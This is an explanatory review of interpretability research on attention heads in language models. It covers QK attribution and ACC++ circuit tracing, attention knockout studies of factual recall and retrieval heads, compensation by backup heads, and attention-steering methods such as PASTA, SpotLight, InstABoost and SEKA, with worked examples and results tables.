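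The line-width head doesn't provide an example either. A neuron in a feed-forward layer writes along a single direction, so if it has several meanings, later parts of the model need other neurons to tell those meanings apart. A head can write along many directions, so it could handle years in one and line breaks in another without help from any other head. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head does so.

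Jermyn and colleagues also tried to learn simple pairs of features directly from queries and keys, where each query feature interacts with only one key feature. Using more than about 1,000 induction features hardly improved the result. They couldn't reproduce the original attention patterns accurately with only a few active pairs. They suspected that such simple pairs can't represent attention efficiently, in which case a short list of top terms may often be an incomplete explanation.

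### Explanations without learned features

If the dictionary used for QK attribution misses a property, the part of the attention score that depends on that property ends up in the error terms. Kamath and colleagues had this problem when they tried to find out how the "correct answer" feature arises, because errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) take directions from the head's own weights instead of the dictionary. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K into pairs of directions, one for the reading token and one for the token being read, and each pair contributes separately to the attention score. They found that 20 or fewer of the 64 pairs in a GPT-2 small head, and often only two or three, could approximate a score.

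*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a method called ACC++. For a chosen attention weight, ACC++ splits the token's vector into what each earlier component added along each direction. It then estimates how much each signal raised the weight, and removes the most important ones until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the components that produced those signals traces a circuit back through the model.

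Unlike QK attribution, ACC++ takes the softmax into account. It scales all the scores up from zero and adds up each signal's effect on the weight along the way. In the line-break example, the first token's weight rises from an even 0.333 to 0.665. Applying the calculation to the terms in the table attributes about 0.31 of this increase to the rhyme and 0.02 to the errors. None is attributed to the general preference, which is correct because it raised all the scores equally.

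Franco and colleagues tested the method on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The table compares circuit sizes with those from an earlier version of the method. Pythia is a family of open models made for research.

| Model | Components, earlier method | Components, ACC++ | Connections, earlier method | Connections, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
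|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

A language model described each signal from the texts where it was strongest. The signal counted as interpretable if a judge model matched the description to those texts significantly more often than to random ones. This is a lenient test, but more than two thirds of the signals in Gemma, by far the largest of the three models, failed it.

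Removing or strengthening the signals that ACC++ selects substantially changed the models' performance on the task, while doing the same to random signals had much weaker effects. This is better evidence than the drop in attention weight when a signal is removed, which is bound to happen because ACC++ selects signals for that effect.

The traces also showed that one GPT-2 head can attend to the right name in response to different signals. If that name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the later head responds to this mark. If the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The answer-selection head similarly keeps its role while its signals change, but the models and methods differ too much for either result to confirm the other.

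Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare how queries and keys vary together when a property chosen by the researcher matches and when it doesn't. They use the difference to find the directions related to that property. They tested the method on small heads that they trained on artificial data, where the correct answer was known. It recovered the right number of directions unless the head had too few dimensions to keep the properties apart.

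They then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that attend to items of a requested category in a list. Five directions represented five categories. Swapping the values of two tokens, such as a fruit and an animal, along these directions moved much more attention than swapping along random directions did, but some attention did not move. The method can therefore show that an explanation is incomplete, although it finds only properties that someone thought to look for.

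### What other researchers can check

Nobody outside Anthropic can fully repeat the experiments on Claude Haiku 3.5, because its weights aren't public. Anthropic has published a demonstration with some of the model's heads and stored attributions for a few examples. The viewer is in Anthropic's *headvis* repository, which the company doesn't maintain, and users have to write most of the code that connects it to a model. They also need their own trained dictionary for QK and OV attribution.

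Heads in open models are easier to view. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. The pages were made in collaboration with Anthropic. The example given is an induction head in Qwen 3.5 0.8B that follows repetitions of a species name. It shows that the viewer works on other models, but not that the descriptions of the Claude heads are correct.

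Those descriptions are based on four heads, and the researchers chose the line-width head because its behaviours separated cleanly. They also studied one link at a time. A head might attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the preferred kind higher scores. Luger and colleagues point out that their analysis would miss such a rule, and they don't know how common these rules are.

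## Blocking attention links to trace information

Attention knockout tests whether a model's answer depends on a link between two tokens. The researcher stops one token from attending to the other, lets the model finish, and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) developed the method to study how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Splitting a score into features can explain why a head attends to a token, but knockout is what tests whether the answer depends on the information the head reads there.

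### Removing a link

A knockout adds minus infinity to the chosen attention score, so the link's weight becomes zero and the other weights in the row rise. The table shows the three-token example when the third token can no longer attend to the second.

| | Weight on first | Weight on second | Weight on third | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | (0.311, 0.090) |
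| Second token blocked | 0.881 | 0 | 0.119 | (0.088, 0.119) |

The first number in the output falls by 0.223, because the head loses the second token's contribution of 0.245 and the first token offsets only a little of that loss. The second number rises, even though the third token's value vector hasn't changed. A knockout therefore removes one token's information and amplifies everything else the head reads, and the measured drop combines both effects.

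Geva and colleagues blocked the chosen links in every head of several neighbouring layers at once, since the same information could otherwise reach a token one layer later. The blocked window spanned 9 of the 48 layers in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They moved the window through the model and recorded the drop at each position. They used 1,209 factual sentences for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly, so the results describe only successful recall.

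### From subject to answer

In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music" and the remaining words express the relation. The model predicts the next word from the last token, "by", so Geva and colleagues blocked the attention links that carry information to "by" from the rest of the sentence. Blocking the links from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%, for example from 0.50 to 0.20. Blocking the links from the relation in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

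Other experiments suggested that information about the subject builds up at its final token before the last token of the prompt reads it. If the last token could read only the subject's final token ("Music" in the example), the prediction usually stayed the same. If it could read only an earlier subject token, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50–100%. Geva and colleagues then used the model's output layer to convert the vector at the subject's final token into a list of 50 likely words, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling ten early feed-forward layers at this position reduced it by about 88%, while cancelling ten attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

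From this they inferred three steps. Early feed-forward layers collect facts about the subject at the subject's final token, the relation reaches the last token of the sentence, and that last token then attends to the subject and extracts the fact that fits the relation. In 68.2% of GPT-2's sentences, the attention output of at least one layer had the model's answer as its top word. Blocking attention to the subject cut this to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the relation cut it to 31.5%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads do more than pass on a finished answer. In 30.2% of these extractions, a head's OV circuit linked the subject to the answer by itself. For example, one head maps "iPod" to "Apple".

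The last step has the best support, because the links and the extracted answer indicate the same layers. The evidence for the first step depends on reading intermediate vectors through the output layer, which Geva and colleagues describe as an approximation, especially in early layers. Almost a third of the sentences also show no extraction by attention.

Wider windows produced larger drops. When Geva and colleagues blocked the relation in only one layer of GPT-2 at a time, the probability hardly changed. The order of the two peaks was stable across the wider windows, so it is a firmer result than the 60% figure.

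Part of that 60% drop probably has nothing to do with the subject. GPT-2 uses the first token as an attention sink, and in many of the sentences that token belongs to the subject, so blocking attention to the subject also blocks attention to the sink. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, the largest drop shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%.

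### Factual recall in other models

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, repeated the test on 672 facts that all their main models completed correctly. Besides GPT-2, they studied Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Their computation can be rewritten as a table of token-to-token weights, so researchers can block single links in them too. In every model, blocking the subject in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer. GPT-2 depended on the relation in early layers, while the Mamba models depended on it in late ones. Llama 3 and Mistral, which are also transformers, behaved like GPT-2.

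*Paths Not Taken* (2025) extended the test to other languages. Blocking either the subject or the relation caused large drops in layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts. This supports the idea that information flows directly to the last token, but the two stages are less clearly separated than in the original experiment.

The first step seems to generalize less across models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), early feed-forward layers mattered most at the subject's final token in GPT and Llama models, as Geva and colleagues had found. In Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. However, replacing the attention outputs in these two models with corrupted ones had little effect. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the test not fully suppressing attention, and knocking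 out whole attention layers directly supported their explanation. The results are a reason not to assume that every model stores facts in the same place, but the conflicting test makes it less certain that these two models store them in early attention layers.

### Heads that retrieve text

Researchers can also switch off whole heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that find a sentence in a long text. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short statement (the needle) in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asks the model for it. One needle was the statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

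A head copies a needle token if it attends most to that token at the moment when the model generates the same token. For each head,

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all needle tokens.

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called every head above 0.1 a retrieval head. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5 families, 3–6% of heads qualified, and 45–73% scored zero. Further training hardly changed which heads were retrieval heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same copying criterion.

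The score shows only that a head attended to a word while the model wrote it, so Wu and colleagues tested whether the model needed these heads by masking the top 50, about 5% of the total. Every model's score on the needle test fell below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. The models still wrote fluently. With some retrieval heads masked, the answer might mention the sandwich but omit the park. With all of them masked, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Mistral 7B also got worse at answering questions about recent news articles, and its F1 score fell by up to 23.1%. Masking made little difference when it answered from its own knowledge without written reasoning.

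Random heads are a weak control, since about half of all heads never copy anything from the needle and a random set may come from less important layers. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) added stricter controls for vision-language models. A model can't copy its answer word for word from a photograph, so they scored heads by the attention mass from the question to the relevant text or image. They then subtracted the mass that the same evidence received when the question was "N/A". The table gives scores for Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about long documents and slide decks.

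| Benchmark | No heads masked | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 48.2% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| SlideVQA | 71.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% |

Masking random heads lowered performance by 16.0 and 18.6 points, so some of the damage comes from removing that many heads, whichever they are. Masking the retrieval heads lowered it by a further 26.5 and 43.7 points. In needle tests, masking random heads from the same layers also did less harm than masking the retrieval heads. Li and colleagues then kept the heads running and blocked only the links that carry evidence to the question and answer tokens. Retrieval still dropped substantially, which is the best evidence here that the heads matter because of what they attend to.

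A fixed list of retrieval heads is a simplification. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying criterion to each generated token separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads met the criterion at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at some point. Masking the heads active at each step hurt retrieval more than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list. That comparison gives the changing set an advantage, because Lin and colleagues first ran the model normally to see which heads were attending to the token it was about to generate.

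### When other heads take over

A small drop after a knockout doesn't prove that the removed part was unused. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes the kind of sentence that Franco and colleagues later used, in which John gives something away and the model must name Mary as the recipient. Three heads, which they called name movers, attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Removing all three reduced performance only slightly, when it should have ruined the prediction.

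The knockout lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one by only 5%. The lead is the difference between the two names' output scores, which averaged 3.56 before the knockout. A lead of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, and a lead 5% smaller still makes it about 29 times as likely. The drop was small because other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest of these backup name movers. Four of them behaved much like the name movers even before the knockout, but the others behaved differently, and one normally copied the subject of the clause.

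Wang and colleagues suspected that models develop backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that other layers compensate for a missing attention layer even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation head by head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but removing one usually still caused a small, noticeable change in its output.

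Compensation can also fail. When Lin and colleagues masked the currently active retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the model began using others, including several from the fixed list of the top 20. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time they had masked 20 heads per step. Some functions may therefore become apparent only when enough heads are removed.

Wang and colleagues looked for missed backups by removing the same heads from the full model and from their proposed 26-head circuit, then comparing the two. Removing randomly chosen heads gave similar results in both, but a search for the worst case found a set whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original lead. Their circuit explained normal behaviour well, but it left out some of the model's backups.

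### Damage from the removal itself

A knockout can also exaggerate a part's importance by putting the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. If a head always adds roughly the same vector, later layers may rely on it, and setting the head's output to zero then disrupts them even if the head carries no useful information. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This preserved what the head contributes to any such sentence and removed its information about the original names.

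Large removals are more likely to damage the model as a whole. When Li and colleagues masked 10% of the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B instead of 5%, the model much more often repeated a phrase until it reached its length limit. A low retrieval score in that case reflects general damage more than the loss of a specific function. Endy and colleagues blocked attention across a window of 9 layers in their main experiments, which covered 37.5% of the layers in their smallest models. Blocking hurt those models far more than larger ones, so comparing performance drops across model sizes can be misleading.

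Blocking a link sometimes improves the model's prediction. In Mamba-1 and the related Falcon-Mamba, blocking the last token's link to itself in the final layers raised the correct answer's probability to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this. Training is unlikely to have kept a link that only did harm, so the jump may reflect the edited state more than the link's usual role.

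### Two routes from an image to an answer

Models that answer questions about images provide the strongest correction to knockout findings. The last token can get image information directly from the image tokens, or through question tokens that have already attended to the image. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) blocked the links between these groups and concluded that the information travels through the question. But another knockout study found a direct route for recognising objects.

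Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, compared knockout with patching, using pairs of images that give different answers to the same question. While the model processed the first image, they replaced the vectors at the question tokens, in every layer, with those from its run on the second. If the answer matches the first image, it must come from the image tokens, and if it matches the second, it must come from the question tokens. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-4B on natural images, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

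| Task | Answer follows image tokens | Answer follows question tokens | Accuracy change, last token can't read image | Accuracy change, question can't read image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object | 96.7% | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relate two objects' positions | 8.6% | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Locate an object | 10.1% | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

For recognition, patching shows that the last token normally reads the object from the image. The knockout alone would suggest otherwise, because blocking that link makes the model use the question tokens, which hold the same information. Salazar and colleagues confirmed this by feeding the model random noise as an image and inserting question-token vectors from a real photograph. The model still identified the object in 81.9% of cases.

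This compensation between whole routes is more complete than the backup Wang and colleagues found between heads. Knockout tests whether the model can manage without a link, not whether it normally uses the link. Patching is also limited because it mixes vectors from two images, which creates a conflict that never arises in normal use. A route that is overridden in this conflict might still contribute when the routes agree. The recognition finding on photographs rests on only 61 pairs, although synthetic images gave the same result.

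The effect of a knockout also depends on when it is applied. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) let Qwen2.5-VL-32B attend to the image while it processed the question, then blocked attention to the image while it wrote the answer. This did not reduce accuracy when the model answered immediately, but it did when the model wrote out its reasoning. On a counting task, blocking the image after 32 tokens of reasoning reduced accuracy about two thirds as much as blocking it from the first token, and blocking it after 64 tokens reduced accuracy only slightly. The loss also disappeared when the prompt listed the objects' colours, which the model needed for counting. Osaka and colleagues warn that a loss of zero does not prove the model did not use the image, since other routes may compensate and individual answers can change in both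 directions without changing the average.

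## Steering a language model towards marked text

Attention steering raises or lowers the attention that chosen tokens receive while a model runs. Researchers use knockouts to find out what an answer depended on, and steering to change the answer, for instance when a model overlooks an instruction at the end of a long prompt. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, a steering method meant as an equivalent of bold type for language models. The user marks part of the prompt, and PASTA makes selected heads attend mostly to the marked tokens without changing the model's parameters.

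### How PASTA shifts the weights

In each selected head, PASTA multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by 0.01. It then divides each row by its new total so that the weights again sum to one. If the user marks the third token in the three-token example, the first two weights fall from 0.665 and 0.245 to 0.0067 and 0.0024, and the row total becomes 0.099. Division then raises the third token's weight from 0.09 to 0.91, and the head's output moves from (0.311, 0.090) to (0.031, 0.908).

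Each marked token's attention weight grows by a factor of 100 relative to the unmarked ones. Adding 4.6 to the token's score before the softmax would have the same effect, because e^4.6 is about 100. The ratios among the marked tokens don't change, so a head that gave one word of an instruction more weight than another still does. Zhang and colleagues rejected adding a constant to the marked weights after the softmax, since a large constant would make those weights nearly equal.

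The first token in the example resembles an attention sink. PASTA reduces a sink's weight just as it does any other unmarked token's, so a head that was idle now has to attend to the marked text. In the example, the head's output vector becomes almost three times as long. This may be one reason steering some heads does more harm than good.

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues had already edited attention in a text-to-image model, where each region of the picture attends to the words of the prompt, in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022). To replace one object with another, they reused the original picture's attention maps while the model generated the new one, which preserved the layout. To strengthen or weaken the effect of a word, they multiplied its weights by a number between −2 and 2. They left the other weights unchanged, so the rows no longer had to sum to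 one. Doubling the third token's weight in this way would change the example's output to (0.311, 0.180), without reducing what the other tokens contribute. The paper's evidence was mainly example pictures.

### Choosing heads and testing them

To choose heads, Zhang and colleagues steered each one separately on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks, then ranked the heads on each task by the model's performance. PASTA steers only the heads that rank near the top on every task. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so the ranking takes about four million runs, but it only needs to be done once per model. When Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off at the top 400, 53 heads qualified on all four tasks. If the rankings were unrelated, only about 24 would be expected to qualify, so heads that help with one task tend to help with others.

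Two of the tasks marked an instruction that followed a short biography. One instruction was to give the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format, and the other was to replace "he" and "she" with "they" and then name the occupation. The other two tasks marked information. One marked the biography's first sentence, which states the person's occupation, and asked for that occupation. The other gave an old fact and a new fact that contradicts it, marked the new one, and checked which the model assigned the higher probability. The table gives percentages for LLaMA-7B. The averages also include two stricter measures that the table omits.

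| Method | Valid JSON | Correct answer in JSON | Pronouns changed | Correct occupation | New fact preferred | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (zero-shot) | 60.0 | 54.9 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 58.5 | 67.3 |
| Asterisks around the text | 18.6 | 12.7 | 39.1 | 90.6 | 57.7 | 49.4 |
| Three solved examples (few-shot) | 84.9 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 73.5 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on the other three tasks | 88.2 | 49.1 | 83.7 | 93.5 | 98.8 | 85.9 |
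| PASTA, heads chosen on all four tasks | 96.6 | 85.1 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 99.6 | 95.5 |

The score of 85.9 is the better estimate of how PASTA would do on a new task, because reaching 95.5 required 1,000 labelled examples of the task being tested. Even 85.9 is well above the few-shot average. Marking text with asterisks made LLaMA much worse at both instruction tasks, so PASTA's gain doesn't come merely from indicating which text matters.

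The tasks differ in how much the user must already know. To mark an instruction, a user only has to know which sentence is the instruction. In the occupation and new-fact tasks, the marked text contains the answer, so whoever marks it must already know where the answer is. The near-perfect scores on these two tasks show that the model uses the marked text, but not that steering helps it find the right text.

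### Correct format, wrong answer

PASTA raised the share of GPT-J's outputs in valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share with the correct occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. An answer counted as correct only if it was in valid JSON, so dividing the second share by the first gives the accuracy of the valid outputs, shown in the last column.

| GPT-J on the JSON task | Valid JSON | Correct answer | Correct among valid outputs |
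|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 28.8% | 25.1% | 87% |
| PASTA | 91.5% | 18.6% | 20% |
| Plain prompt, reworded instruction | 63.3% | 50.3% | 79% |
| PASTA, reworded instruction | 77.5% | 68.1% | 88% |
| PASTA, heads chosen for JSON only | 85.7% | 79.4% | 93% |

PASTA moved attention to the request for JSON, and so away from the biography that names the occupation. GPT-J's average over all four tasks still rose from 45.0 to 85.2, so the average alone doesn't show the problem. The problem was milder in LLaMA. When Zhang and colleagues chose its heads using the other three tasks, valid JSON rose by 28 points but correct answers fell by 6.

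The last two rows of the table show that different wording or different heads can avoid this loss, giving both the format and the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that steering more heads in LLaMA made it follow the instructions more closely, but beyond some point its answers became less accurate and its text less fluent. Steering all heads made its JSON results worse than no steering. They suggest that steering too many heads overamplifies the marked text at the expense of other information the model needs, and they recommend steering 50 to 150.

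### Steering every head

Two later methods avoid the search for heads by steering all of them more gently. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) proposes SpotLight, which acts only where the marked text receives too little attention. It computes the attention mass ψ on the marked text, which is the sum of the weights on its tokens. If ψ is below a target t, SpotLight adds log(t/ψ) to the score of every marked token.

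Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler rule, InstABoost, in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. It adds the same constant B to the score of every instruction token, in every head and layer. This multiplies the token's weight by e^B before the row is rescaled. They tuned the multiplier between 1 and 20, or B between 0 and about 3. Both methods add to the scores before the softmax, so like PASTA they preserve the ratios among the marked tokens' weights.

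The table compares the rules for different starting values of the attention mass on the marked text.

| Mass before steering | PASTA | SpotLight, target 0.3 | InstABoost, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.231 | 0.007 |
| 0.090 (the three-token example) | 0.908 | 0.248 | 0.422 |
| 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.881 |

SpotLight misses its target in the first two rows. Guardieiro and colleagues describe it as enforcing a minimum attention mass, but the formula in both papers gives less. In the three-token example, SpotLight multiplies the third token's weight by 0.3/0.09, which brings it to 0.3. The row then sums to 1.21, and dividing by this total leaves 0.248. Venkateswaran and Contractor derive the general result themselves:

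new mass = t / (1 + t − ψ).

They also prove that whenever SpotLight intervenes, the new mass lies between t/(1 + t) and the target t. Reaching exactly 0.3 in the example would take a factor of 4.33 instead of 3.33. The shortfall matters little at the target of 0.1 that Venkateswaran and Contractor used in their main experiments, where the new mass is at least 0.091.

The methods differ most in heads that had almost ignored the marked text. SpotLight raises an attention mass of 0.001 to 0.231, while InstABoost raises it only to 0.007. Guardieiro and colleagues justify steering every head on the grounds that a modest constant changes little in a head that wasn't attending to the instruction. This may also help explain why InstABoost can steer all heads when PASTA can't, since PASTA's factor of 100 is five times the largest multiplier tried with InstABoost. SpotLight does change inattentive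 heads, but with a target of 0.1 it leaves at least 90% of their attention on other text. The models are also newer and trained to follow instructions, so they may tolerate steering better than the 2023 LLaMA.

Venkateswaran and Contractor also tried scaling the weights after the softmax to match the target, but this did much worse at high targets. They attribute this to abrupt changes in the attention distribution. That explanation is incomplete, because multiplying a group of weights and rescaling the row is equivalent to adding a constant to their scores before the softmax. The two versions must have differed in how much attention they moved or in how they rescaled the rows.

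### Competition between instruction and context

Guardieiro and colleagues explain the effects of steering with Logicbreaks, a simplified model of reasoning that treats the prompt as a set of rules of the form "if these facts hold, add that fact". At each step, the model divides nearly all its attention equally among the rules whose conditions hold. Some of these rules come from the instruction, and the rest come from the user's question, the background text and the facts established so far.

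Suppose m instruction rules and k other rules are active. InstABoost adds B to the score of each instruction rule, which gives each of these rules a weight of e^B / (m e^B + k) and each other rule a weight of 1 / (m e^B + k). The model multiplies each rule's weight by a fixed scale to get its contribution. It accepts a fact if the total contribution is at least 2/3 and rejects it if the total is at most 1/3. The table uses one instruction rule, four other rules and a scale of 5.

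| B | Weight of the instruction rule | Weight of each other rule | Contribution of each other rule | Strength needed to override, relative to B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.149 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.834 | 0.042 | 0.21 | 4.8 |

Boosting protects against conflicting text, which at B = 3 has to be 4.8 times as strong to erase an established fact or force in a false one (last column). But boosting also weakens useful rules from the context. Such a rule still works at B = 1, when it contributes 0.74, but fails at B = 3, when it contributes 0.21 (second-to-last column). In the JSON task, for example, the instruction could supply the rule "write the answer as JSON", while the biography supplies the rule that identifies the occupation. Too large a boost would produce valid JSON with the wrong occupation, as happened with PASTA in GPT-J.

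The theory also predicts that boosting protects an instruction less as the context grows. With 99 other rules instead of four, B = 3 multiplies the required strength by only 1.2.

Guardieiro and colleagues tested the theory on a small model trained to apply such rules. As they raised B, an interfering passage had to be repeated more times before the model went wrong. Without interference, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at B = 2.5. The experiment supports the predicted benefit, but B was too small for the drawback to appear clearly. A real language model doesn't attend equally to all relevant rules, and ordinary text isn't divided into rules. The theory can therefore explain the direction of the trade-off but can't determine which B to use.

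They also give a proof that SpotLight suppresses useful context when its target is high, but the proof doesn't apply to SpotLight as published. It assumes that the steered mass is at least the target, whereas SpotLight's formula keeps that mass at or below the target when it intervenes. A higher target does still leave less attention for the context.

### Editing the keys

PASTA changes weights that the model has already computed, so it can't run with FlashAttention, which never stores the full matrix. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid this problem by editing the keys of marked tokens before the model computes any scores. Their method, SEKA, replaces each such key k with

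k′ = k + gPk,

where P is a projection matrix that keeps only the part of the key lying along certain directions, and g sets the strength. FlashAttention then works with the edited keys as it would with any others.

The edit adds g qᵀPk / √d to the score for a query q, and this amount can be negative. Suppose the third token's score of 0 in the example comes from the query (1, 1) and the key (1, −1), and we leave out the division by √d. If g is 1 and P keeps only the first entry, the key becomes (2, −1) and the score rises to 1, which raises the weight from 0.090 to 0.212. If P keeps only the second entry, the key becomes (1, −2) and the score falls to −1, which lowers the weight to 0.035. SEKA can therefore reduce attention to the marked token if P keeps the wrong directions.

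Li and colleagues find useful directions by comparing the keys of the same passage in three prompts: one with a question that makes the passage relevant, one with an irrelevant question and one with no question. They look for the directions along which the keys without a question and the keys with a relevant question vary together most strongly. The full method adds a second projection, with its own strength, built from the directions along which the keys without a question and the keys with an irrelevant question vary together least. SEKA edits a head only if relevance changes its keys by more than a chosen threshold. Most of these heads are in the middle and later layers, which fits earlier findings on retrieval heads.

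The table compares SEKA with PASTA on newer models, using three of the original tasks. The last column uses random directions instead of the learned ones.

| Model and task | Plain prompt | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA | SEKA, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, new fact preferred | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct occupation | 76.1 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
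| Qwen3-8B, pronouns changed | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, new fact preferred | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, correct occupation | 91.3 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 91.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, pronouns changed | 93.9 | 95.8 | 68.5 | 97.7 | 47.3 |

SEKA's large advantage over PASTA is in Gemma. In Gemma 3 12B, the learned directions do much better than random ones. In Qwen3-8B, random directions do nearly as well, so most of the gain there can't come from learning what is relevant. On average, a random projection keeps a fixed share of the original dot product, so it tends to strengthen whatever match the query and key already had.

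Asterisks help in every row, which wasn't true of LLaMA in 2023. On the pronoun task, Qwen3-8B is nearly perfect without any steering. A user of a recent model might therefore try ordinary emphasis first. Li and colleagues replaced the original pronoun measure because an empty answer could score well on it, so PASTA's 2023 results on that task should be read with some caution.

SEKA's clearest advantage is that it adds little time or memory. On prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, Qwen3-8B took 0.55 seconds per prompt without steering, 0.58 with SEKA and 1.58 with PASTA. For ten prompts at once, peak memory was 27.6 gigabytes without steering, 27.7 with SEKA and 50.8 with PASTA. A variant, AdaSEKA, learns projections from four datasets and mixes them to suit each prompt. It took 0.82 seconds and needed 43.2 gigabytes.

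InstABoost shouldn't need the full matrix either, because a mask shared by all heads can hold the constant it adds. SpotLight is harder to speed up because it must compute the current attention mass before it can calculate what to add. With SpotLight, Llama 3.1 8B took 4.9 seconds instead of 3.7 to answer a typical prompt from one instruction benchmark.

Li and colleagues also tested SEKA on long prompts, where models often overlook information in the middle. They gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer to a question. Steering towards roughly passages 5 to 25 raised accuracy so much for answers in the middle that the usual dip there became a peak. Steering towards all 30 passages didn't remove the dip and sometimes deepened it slightly, as one would expect if emphasis works only by contrast with other text. Steering fewer heads, about 41 to 48 of the 288 sets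 of keys in Qwen3-8B, could even out accuracy across positions with little loss for answers near the start or end. PASTA generally reduced accuracy on this task.

### Adherence, fluency and relevance

A steered model can follow its instruction and still write badly or ignore the user's question. The papers therefore measure up to three properties of the output: whether it follows the instruction (adherence), reads well (fluency) and responds to the question (relevance).

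Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Without steering, the models followed every instruction in 43% of its prompts on average. PASTA raised this to 44% and SpotLight to 51%. With ten instructions per prompt, the figures were 17% without steering, 18% with PASTA and 23% with SpotLight. On questions that require combining two facts from different passages, marking those facts raised the share of exact answers from 50% to 52% with PASTA and 55% with SpotLight. A model trained to rate responses rated SpotLight's answers above the unsteered ones about half the time or more on most tasks, so the steering didn't noticeably damage the writing.

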